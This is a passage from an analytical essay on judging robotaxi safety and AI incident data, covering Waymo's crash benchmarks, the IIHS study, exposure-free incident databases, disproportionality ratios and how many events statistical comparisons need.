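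Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the fleet operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where the fleet has driven relatively little. They weight each small area's human crash rate by the share of the fleet's miles driven there, because using a county average for a fleet that works mostly downtown would repeat the mistake in the earlier worked example. The resulting benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

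Waymo next adjusts its benchmark for injury crashes as a whole to include those that people never report to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the police-reported number is divided by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. If some of those crashes also go unreported, it understates its reductions for those outcomes.

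Across all cities, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction, the benchmark would be 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

The last step is to multiply the benchmark by the fleet's mileage, which gives the number of crashes human drivers would have had. At 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, they would have had about 1,023 in 271.3 million miles, while Waymo's cars had about 182. Researchers can do the same for each type of crash.

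### Waymo's crashes by type

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of this analysis. It covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Compared with the human benchmark, the rate of these collisions was 96% lower for those causing injuries (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% lower for those in which an airbag fired (76% to 98%). The reductions were also statistically significant for injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, for single-vehicle crashes, and for secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision. No crash type showed a statistically significant increase.

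The company's newer figures cover almost five times the distance. The table gives the main types of injury crash.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
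| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |

For the most severe outcome, the benchmark implies about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo reports about 3.

The pedestrian, cyclist and motorcycle figures are too close to rank. Each is based on only seven to nine crashes, so chance could account for the differences between them. The comparison with human drivers is much more reliable because those gaps are so wide.

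These totals combine many releases of Waymo's software. The company explains that splitting the mileage into smaller portions would weaken the statistics, and researchers studying features such as automatic braking have long pooled data across versions and even manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the overall effect on safety, but the totals don't show how any one version makes decisions.

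### The insurers' count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) accounts for under-reporting by removing from the robotaxi record the crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, instead of adding missing crashes to the human record. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies. Many were duplicates or updates, leaving 977 separate incidents. They dropped 239 because the incident happened off public roads, wasn't really a crash or occurred while a human was driving, and two more because they were inadequately described. For each of the other 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. They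 always answered yes if an airbag had deployed, and usually no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where no two did.

Only 159 crashes passed, including 79 marked "maybe". Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 without a human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

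Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco (Austin had too few crashes to tell). San Francisco has the weakest result of the three in this analysis but the strongest on Waymo's own page, where injury crashes are down 90% there, 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. The two analyses use different years and severities, but comparing their human injury-crash rates per million miles shows that much of the reversal comes from the benchmarks.

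| City | IIHS human rate | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the under-reporting correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for almost all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark without the correction is still 3.6 times as high as the one Teoh and colleagues used, probably because they took the average for the whole urbanised area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive most. If those streets are that much more dangerous, the IIHS figure of 35% understates the fleet's safety advantage. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.56 to 0.86 per million miles across the three cities, so the differences between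 its percentages by city mostly reflect how dangerous human driving is in each place.

Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is below the benchmark even when the two methods are combined in a way that is unfavourable to Waymo. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, more than IIHS does, but this is still 47% below the low IIHS benchmark of 1.27.

The IIHS data provide little evidence about who was hurt. Waymo's 64 crashes included one with a pedestrian, three with cyclists and one with a motorcyclist. The crash rate with cyclists was 1.19 times that of human drivers, but three crashes are far too few to contradict the reduction that Waymo reports.

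### Objections to the benchmarks

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside who could be hurt in a crash, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 were driven without a passenger, according to California data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty.

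Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which an airbag fired in any vehicle are also down by 82%. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole improvement, though they do explain part of it. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes overall and in 44% of those with people in the car, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Occupancy therefore accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity, although this adjustment is rough because trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed. If the same proportions applied to Waymo's full record and every car carried someone, injury crashes would be about 1.6 times as common, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to about 72%.

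Empty cars are a bigger problem for comparisons between victims. They lower the injury rate for occupants without making pedestrians safer, so a fleet could appear to protect its passengers especially well just because its cars often drive empty.

The mix of roads is harder to adjust for. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes (though the limit was missing for almost a quarter of those). Crashes on slow roads tend to be milder. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes, and crash rates are generally higher late at night. Waymo's weighting by area accounts for differences between neighbourhoods but not between hours of the day, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. Nobody has published the mileage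 by speed limit and time of day that would show which bias is larger.

Another complaint is that the average driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average doesn't make a fleet "safe". Their benchmark describes how people drive rather than how well they could. The age of the cars seems to matter less. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which bodily injury claims for its cars were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models.

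Much of this evidence comes from Waymo, which supplies the mileage, files the crash reports and employs the researchers who developed the benchmark. But federal law requires the reports, NHTSA can act on inconsistencies, and Waymo publishes files that let others repeat the calculation. The IIHS study offers stronger reassurance because outside researchers chose a different method and also found a large reduction. They still relied on Waymo's mileage, however, and made many of their judgments from the companies' own descriptions.

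Those descriptions can mislead. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, separate data on the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model reached the same conclusion in only 7. Its answers tended to follow the company's account, even though it was instructed to ignore fault and consider only the geometry. An auditor who wants to know how a fleet distributes harm should therefore use the coded fields wherever they exist.

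### What the split by victim says about priorities

Human driving is far from as safe as it could be. A driver who puts down a phone, for example, makes both pedestrians and the people in the car safer. Software that watches in all directions and never gets tired can protect both groups better, almost regardless of how it weighs them. The weights matter once such improvements run out and sparing one group means hurting more of the other. A benchmark comparison measures how far the fleet has moved from human driving, but not the weight it gives pedestrians relative to passengers at its current crash rates.

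The size of each reduction also depends on how badly people drive around each group and how well the software detects that group. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, more than injury crashes with pedestrians, but this does not show that the software gives the most weight to people at intersections. Human drivers often turn left across oncoming traffic, for example, and Jang found that the share of crashes involving such turns was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers.

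Other drivers' decisions also affect the split. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end crashes, and the Waymo was usually in front. In the IIHS data, it was in front in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Jang calculated the ratio of how often vehicles strike others from behind to how often they are struck. The ratio is 1 among human drivers, because every rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck, but it was 0.12 for driverless vehicles. A reduction of only 48% in these crashes may therefore reflect the behavior of the drivers behind more than Waymo's software.

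The drivers behind may not be entirely responsible for rear-end crashes, though. A robotaxi that brakes hard for a pedestrian makes the person safer but increases the risk that the car behind will hit it. Teoh and colleagues use this case to explain their coding, which counts such a crash as a rear-end crash and not a pedestrian crash unless a vehicle touches the pedestrian. So the harm from protecting pedestrians could appear in a different row of the table from the benefit. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers' cars, with an interval that just includes no difference. Pedestrian crashes fell by more, which is compatible with such a trade-off but doesn't show that it happened.

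Airbag deployments offer the closest available comparison in the public data between a car's own occupants and everyone else. Airbags deployed in the Waymo itself in 0.05 crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 1.06, a reduction of 95%. They deployed in any vehicle in 0.29 crashes per million miles, against 1.61. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed only in another vehicle, which was 0.24 for Waymo and 0.55 for human drivers, a reduction of about 56%.

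A fleet that gives equal weight to its own occupants and to other people could produce these numbers, even though they look like those of a fleet that protects its own occupants much better. Front airbags fire mainly when a car hits something head first, so in a rear-end crash they are more likely to fire in the car behind. A fleet that almost never runs into other cars, but whose cars still get hit, will have few airbags fire in its own vehicles and more in other people's. Airbag deployments also don't measure harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

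### Data that would show a trade-off

The federal reports list only the worst injury in each crash, not who suffered it. In a collision between a Waymo and another car, the injured person could be in either. An auditor would need to know each person's injuries and where each person was. Waymo already requests police reports for crashes with serious injuries, so some of this information should be obtainable. The company prefers not to count injured people per mile, partly because the rate would appear to fall as the fleet grew and more crashes involved two of its own cars. That objection is fair for comparisons with human drivers, but it matters less when comparing injuries inside and outside the same fleet's cars.

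Even complete injury records would not show what else the car could have done. The most useful evidence would come from *conflicts*, when road users will collide unless someone brakes or steers, especially those where protecting one person endangers another. Most conflicts end without contact, so crash reports don't include them. For each conflict, the auditor would need to know which paths the car could have taken and how much risk each path posed to each person. Geisslinger had this information in his simulations.

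Suppose a pedestrian steps out while a van is following a robotaxi closely. Braking at full force lowers the risk to the pedestrian but raises it for the people in the van and the robotaxi. Logs from thousands of such conflicts, with the van at different distances, would show when the software brakes at less than full force. If it starts doing so at the point where full braking would cause two injuries to the others for each pedestrian injury it prevents, it gives a pedestrian's injury twice the weight of theirs. As with lane position, this is the effective weight only if the calculation uses the real risks.

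The empty cars that complicate the benchmark could help here. A planner that weighs its passengers' actual risk against a cyclist's should leave the cyclist more room when the car is empty, because there is nobody inside to protect. Waymo runs cars with and without passengers on the same streets, using the same software. If an auditor compared the two on similar streets, in similar traffic and at similar times of day, and found no difference in lane position, the software would probably be ignoring whether anyone is inside. If the empty cars did keep further from cyclists, the size of the shift, together with the risk curves for that street, would help show how much weight the software gives to passengers.

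## Incident reports without a count of exposure

Researchers can calculate crash rates for Waymo only because the company volunteers its mileage. For most AI systems, the public record lists things that went wrong, with no count of the uses in which nothing did. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that such a record mixes three quantities:

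reports = exposure × harm per use × share of harms reported

If incident reports about a chatbot double in a year, the chatbot may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or news coverage may have encouraged more users to complain.

### What US companies must report about crashes

NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* set out the thresholds that have applied since June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed a tow. Other crashes with property damage go into a monthly report if the damage probably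 exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck something.

Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that its counts are not adjusted for exposure. Companies can also ask the agency to keep the software version confidential. If the agency agrees, an auditor can't separate the crashes of one release from those of another.

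The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises, and most cars with these systems belong to private owners. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data learns of a crash almost immediately, while another may hear of it only if the owner complains, so the company with better data can appear to have the more dangerous cars. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report their annual mileage, and IIHS has urged NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports nationally.

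### AI incident databases and the EU's rules

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors review it before publication. By October 2025, the database held about 1,200 incidents. The OECD runs a similar monitor based on news reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that both are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow or diffuse harms. A hiring tool that ranked some applicants slightly too low for years might never appear in either.

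An entry can also stand for one harm or for thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three drew on wider warnings or statements, including one from OpenAI about its users. They estimated that the entries represented 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Entries rose sixfold and estimated harms rose at least five-thousandfold, but neither increase shows whether the chatbots got worse.

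*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the database with California's mandatory collision reports for automated vehicles. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, and allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to 0.199 at best. The paper also uses each series to sort months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two series agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch probably arises because the database also includes supervised Teslas and a few crashes outside California, but the database is still a poor substitute for mandatory reports.

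The EU's AI Act will require more reports, but later than planned. As DLA Piper (2025) explains, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

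Article 73 obliges providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many hiring tools, to report such incidents to national authorities. This obligation was due to start in August 2026, but amendments took effect on 27 July. They postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponed provisions as the first three sections of Chapter III, which don't include Article 73. But those sections determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect until they apply.

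Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities don't have to publish either kind of report. California's law on frontier AI developers and a New York law that applies from 2027 cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of companies. These laws don't require incident reports to be published either.

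Even with full access, an auditor would have to decide what to count as exposure. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gives three options for hospitals: every output the AI produces, every clinical decision it informs, or every patient encounter in which it is active. Suppose a hospital's AI produces a million risk scores a year, informs 50,000 decisions and is active in 10,000 patient encounters, and ten patients come to harm. The rate of harm is then one in 100,000 scores, one in 5,000 decisions or one in 1,000 encounters. Santoro adds that nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because neither employers nor vendors have to report the number.

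### Comparing shares of reports

Drug regulators similarly receive reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, often without knowing how many people took each drug. Instead of the number of reports, *disproportionality analysis* uses the share of a drug's reports that mention a given side effect, and compares it with an expected share. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains that the expected share usually comes from the rest of the database.

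The same calculation would work for chatbots. In this hypothetical example, an analyst has sorted incident reports by whether they concern dangerous medical advice.

| | Dangerous medical advice | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | c = 100 | d = 800 | 900 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* is the share of Chatbot A's reports that concern medical advice, divided by the same share for the others:

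[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (40/200) / (100/900) = 1.8

The 95% confidence interval is about 1.3 to 2.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The method's advantage is that the ratio would stay at 1.8 if ten times as many people used Chatbot A in the same way, because all its counts would rise tenfold. But the ratio measures only the mix of complaints, so it would also stay at 1.8 if Chatbot A became ten times as dangerous in every respect.

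Publicity can distort that mix. Suppose newspapers cover a poisoning linked to Chatbot A, and its users become twice as likely to report bad medical advice. Without the coverage, 20 of its 180 reports would have been medical, or one in nine, the same share as for the other chatbots. The coverage would then account for the whole signal. The same signal would appear if Chatbot A's users asked more medical questions than the other chatbots' users.

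A surplus in one category also creates an apparent deficit in the others, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Suppose a faulty update makes Chatbot A insult people, and 200 of them complain. Medical advice now accounts for 40 of 400 reports, so the ratio falls from 1.8 to 0.9, although the advice is as bad as before. This is a particular problem when inferring priorities, because a chatbot that refused too many harmless requests would attract complaints about refusals, which would lower the share of reports about harmful answers and make it look safer than it was.

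Such mistakes are familiar in drug safety, where Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, warn that analysts often misunderstand the method's goal and neglect its assumptions. No published study seems to calculate proportional reporting ratios from AI incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage, and notes that finding patterns across incidents requires common categories and a common reporting system. However, Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, sorted 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles in a way that could supply the counts needed to calculate these ratios.

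### Which groups report more than their share

The closest published method is in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025). It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system dealt with, such as all loan applicants. Besides the reports, the analyst has to know the make-up of that wider population.

Dai and colleagues first applied the method to real American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. One version of their test looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. It would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected group.

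The second example combined real mortgage decisions from three large lenders in 2019 with simulated complaints. The aim was to find groups whose applicants were often turned down despite having healthy levels of debt for their income. With the threshold at 1.2 times the expected share, the same version of the test flagged a first group after about 400 to 640 complaints on average, depending on who was assumed to complain. Applicants in the flagged groups were in fact refused this way about 1.7 times as often as the average applicant. When the applicants in the poorest financial health complained most, a faster, less rigorous version with a threshold of 1.6 flagged groups whose true rate of such refusals was only 1.05 times the average.

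The result depends on how much groups differ in how readily they report harm. Suppose a group sends in 1.75 times its expected share of complaints. If it makes at most 1.25 times as many complaints per actual harm as the population does, its true rate of harm is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. But in the simulation where everyone who was refused a loan complained, that ratio of complaints per harm reached 2.3 for one group. At 2.3, the lower bound falls to 0.76, so the same surplus of complaints would no longer show that the group was harmed more often than average.

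### Estimating exposure from drivers who were not at fault

Traffic researchers can estimate missing mileage from crashes with a method called *quasi-induced exposure*. It assumes that a careless driver hits whoever happens to be nearby, so the not-at-fault drivers in two-vehicle crashes are roughly a random sample of the traffic. If 1% of them drive vans, vans probably make up about 1% of the traffic.

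Suppose a city records 10,000 two-vehicle crashes in which exactly one driver was at fault. Fleet B, a robotaxi company that keeps its mileage secret, was the innocent party in 100 of them and at fault in 30. Its share of the innocent vehicles, 1%, is an estimate of its share of the traffic. Its share of the at-fault vehicles is only 0.3%, so it appears to cause these crashes at 30% of the average rate per mile. The 1% estimate can also replace mileage in other comparisons. If Fleet B's cars were involved in 2% of the city's cyclist injuries, they would be injuring cyclists at about twice the average rate per mile.

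The assumption fails if something about the robotaxis makes other drivers more likely to hit them. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than people expect and is often hit from behind, with the other driver blamed each time. If such braking doubled the number of crashes in which Fleet B was the innocent party, Fleet B's true share of the traffic would be only 0.5%, and its at-fault rate would be 60% of the average instead of 30%. The collisions it provoked would have made it look safer than it was. A fleet that was unusually good at avoiding other people's mistakes would seem to drive less than it did, and so look more dangerous than it was.

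An error in assigning fault takes a crash from one side of the ratio and adds it to the other. If Fleet B shifted the blame for 10 of its 30 at-fault crashes, the ratio would fall from 0.3 to 0.18 (20 divided by 110). Koopman objects to letting companies assign blame using data they don't release. The federal reporting thresholds bias the ratio upward. A company must report a minor bump with property damage if its vehicle struck another, but usually not if the other vehicle struck it and the damage was below $1,000.

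Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* covers 45 Waymo crashes over six months that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 24 of them the Waymo was stationary, and in another 7 a vehicle hit it from behind. If we count those 31 as not Waymo's fault, blame Waymo for the other 14 and assume that every crash involved two vehicles, the ratio of at-fault to not-at-fault crashes is 14/31, or about 0.45, compared with 1 for the average vehicle. The calculation is rough, since a stationary robotaxi might be at fault for blocking a lane.

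No published study seems to have applied the full method to a driverless fleet, though Jang's ratio for rear-end crashes uses similar reasoning. Waymo would be a good test case, because researchers could compare the estimated exposure with its published mileage.

### Following up a signal

A ratio of 1.8 for Chatbot A would be a good reason to ask its maker how many medical conversations the chatbot handles and to check a random sample of them. NHTSA uses crash reports in much the same way, to choose crashes to investigate and to look for safety defects, which it can do without knowing the mileage.

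Neither method can produce a trade-off weight, because a weight depends on what else the system could have done. Even if follow-up work proved that Chatbot A gives dangerous medical advice more often than its competitors, the auditor still wouldn't know how many useful answers the chatbot would have to withhold to prevent one dangerous one.

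## How many events a conclusion needs

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles include only seven injury crashes with pedestrians, so any conclusion from this record about how the software treats pedestrians rests on seven events. The high mileage helps only because fewer miles would have produced fewer crashes.

### The Poisson model and the rule of three

If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given distance follows a *Poisson distribution*. When the expected number is μ, the probability of exactly k crashes is:

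P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

The standard deviation, which measures how far such a count typically is from its expected value, is √μ. A fleet expected to have 100 crashes will usually have between 90 and 110, an uncertainty of about 10%. A fleet expected to have four will usually have between two and six, an uncertainty of 50%. The number of miles affects this percentage only through μ, so 100 crashes in ten million miles and 100 crashes in a billion miles give rates with the same percentage uncertainty.

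The number of miles in the human benchmark also has little effect on the uncertainty. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, 71% fewer than the benchmark. The confidence interval is almost the same whether the benchmark covers 100 million human miles or trillions, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the count of 34 Waymo crashes.

A fleet with no crashes still provides some information. The formula gives zero events a probability of e^(−μ), which is about 5% when μ is 3. An observer who sees no events can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 3 divided by the exposure. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A tester who reads a random sample of 3,000 chatbot conversations and finds nothing harmful can rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence. If the chatbot holds ten million conversations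 a day, up to 10,000 of them could still be harmful.

### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a fleet must drive far enough to expect three deaths at that rate, and have none:

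3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, which would cover the same distance in about 16 months. At that pace, the fleet's total would have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026.

But the calculation holds only if nobody died, regardless of fault. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*, a less authoritative source than the federal data, lists one death in a San Francisco collision in January 2025. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, because the expected number of deaths must reach 4.74 before the chance of seeing one or fewer falls to 5%.

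The benchmark also affects the answer. The 1.09 figure is a national average that includes freeways. On the surface streets of Waymo's cities, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six Waymo vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over the fleet's 271.3 million miles. The fleet would pass the 95% test with one fatal crash and narrowly fail with two. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage still too low for a significant result.

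Kalra and Paddock also worked through two harder tasks. Estimating a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 deaths ((1.96/0.2)²), or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it. At 4 million miles a week, these distances would take 42 and 53 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same tasks take only 125 million and 161 million miles for injuries, and Waymo has now driven both distances. The report's warning that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" still applies to deaths, but it no longer applies to Waymo's fleet for injuries.

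### Comparing two groups of victims

Inferring a fleet's priorities is harder than measuring its safety, because the observer has to compare two rate ratios. For example, the observer might divide the number of cyclists the fleet has injured by the number expected from the benchmark, do the same for pedestrians, and test whether the two ratios differ.

A count of a has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√a. On a logarithmic scale, dividing one ratio by the other becomes a subtraction, and the squared uncertainties of the two counts add up. If the benchmarks are exact, the standard error of the logarithm is therefore about:

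√(1/a + 1/b)

The smaller count dominates this formula. With seven pedestrians, even a million cyclists would not bring the standard error below 0.38.

Researchers usually plan a study so that it would raise a false alarm only 5% of the time if there were no difference, and would detect a real difference of a given size 80% of the time. The second figure is the study's *power*. To meet both conditions, the logarithm of the difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With n events in each group and a true difference of a factor k:

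n = 2 · (2.80 / ln k)²

| True difference between the two rate ratios | Events needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 13 |
| 2 times | 33 |
| 1.5 times | 95 |
| 1.2 times | 470 |

Waymo's last three data releases show how far the fleet is from these numbers. Each cell gives Waymo's crashes, then the number expected from human drivers. The road-user columns count crashes with any injury.

| Data through | Million miles | Serious injury or death | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Motorcyclist |
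|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 3 / 38 | 5 / 66 | 7 / 46 | 6 / 31 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 3 / 50 | 6 / 81 | 9 / 56 | 6 / 38 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 3 / 58 | 7 / 93 | 9 / 65 | 8 / 43 |

In the June figures, the rate ratio is 0.14 for cyclists and 0.075 for pedestrians, so the fleet appears to have improved on human driving about 1.8 times as much for pedestrians as for cyclists. The 95% interval for that factor runs from 0.7 to 4.9, so cyclists may have gained more, or pedestrians may have gained almost five times as much. With counts this small, the comparison would reliably detect only a fourfold or larger difference.

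At the current rate of injuries, the fleet would need to drive about 1.3 billion miles to reach 33 pedestrian crashes, or roughly another five years at 4 million miles a week. Reaching 470 would take 18 billion miles and more than 80 years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner. If the software became safer, reaching either number would take longer. Kalra and Paddock noticed that safety, too, becomes harder to measure as the cars improve.

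### Three serious crashes and two in Austin

Waymo reports on its page that, through March 2026, its fleet had 47 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. Dividing 47 by 0.94 gives 50 expected crashes, so three happened, although Waymo doesn't state that number directly.

Three crashes are enough to show that the fleet is much safer than the benchmark. The 95% interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 82% and 99%. But three crashes can't show whom the fleet protects best. Suppose that human drivers' serious crashes hurt people inside vehicles half the time and people outside them the other half. If the software had improved equally on both, all three crashes would still hurt the same group a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time. Even that result wouldn't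 be statistically significant, which would take at least six crashes, all hurting the same group.

The count of three serious crashes may also be incomplete. Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report, and marks the severity as "unknown" if it doesn't have the report by publication. The count stayed at three while the fleet drove another 100 million miles. At the fleet's earlier rate, about two more would be expected over that distance. Seeing none would not be unusual, but some recent crashes may still be awaiting police reports.

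In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin is based on two police-reportable crashes in about 560,000 miles. That is 3.60 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.48 for human drivers. The press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), reports the rate as 4% higher and describes the sample as relatively small. One crash fewer would have made Waymo's rate 48% lower than the human rate, and one more would have made it 55% higher. The interval for the rate ratio runs from about 0.13 to 3.7.

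Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with about 11 injury crashes compared with the 68 expected from the benchmark. Injury crashes are a different measure of severity, but they show no sign of a problem specific to the city.

A clean record in a new city can be just as uninformative. In its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, the fleet had no serious crashes, while the benchmark predicted 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none 30% of the time. Injuries and airbag deployments are more common, and the Atlanta figures for those were already statistically significant.

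Counting a milder outcome is the obvious way to get more events. Waymo has had about 182 injury crashes, 60 times as many as serious ones. Crashes with only property damage would add more, but Waymo (2025) announced that it would stop comparing them with human driving, because the federal reporting rules that took effect in June 2025 cover some minor crashes and not others. A milder outcome can also change what is being measured. Minor collisions between cars often scrape a bumper, but there is no real equivalent for a pedestrian, so adding such crashes would mostly add information about vehicles.

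### Software updates

The formula for n assumes that all the events come from the same decision-maker, but a company may change its software many times while the events accumulate. In the three months to June 2026, Waymo's cars drove about as far as they did in the entire IIHS study, and the totals rose by one pedestrian crash, two motorcycle crashes and no cyclist crashes. If a single software version had driven all those miles, these counts would be all the evidence of how it treated the three groups.

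Even those small changes may partly reflect revisions to Waymo's counts. Its release notes describe several, including one in October 2024 that added injuries of unknown severity. Such revisions barely affect a total of 182, but one reclassified crash can double a quarterly count of one.

Waymo's pooled totals are weighted towards recent versions, since more than a third of the miles come from the first half of 2026. The totals are good enough for reading the system's priorities if updates left those priorities unchanged, but they can't show whether the priorities changed.

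*Partial pooling* is a statistical compromise that estimates each version's rate by combining that version's own count with the average over all versions, relying more on the average when the count is small. This steadies the estimates but assumes that the versions resemble one another. An auditor who suspects that an update shifted the system's priorities would therefore be assuming that most of the shift she is looking for did not happen.

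### Many comparisons and repeated looks

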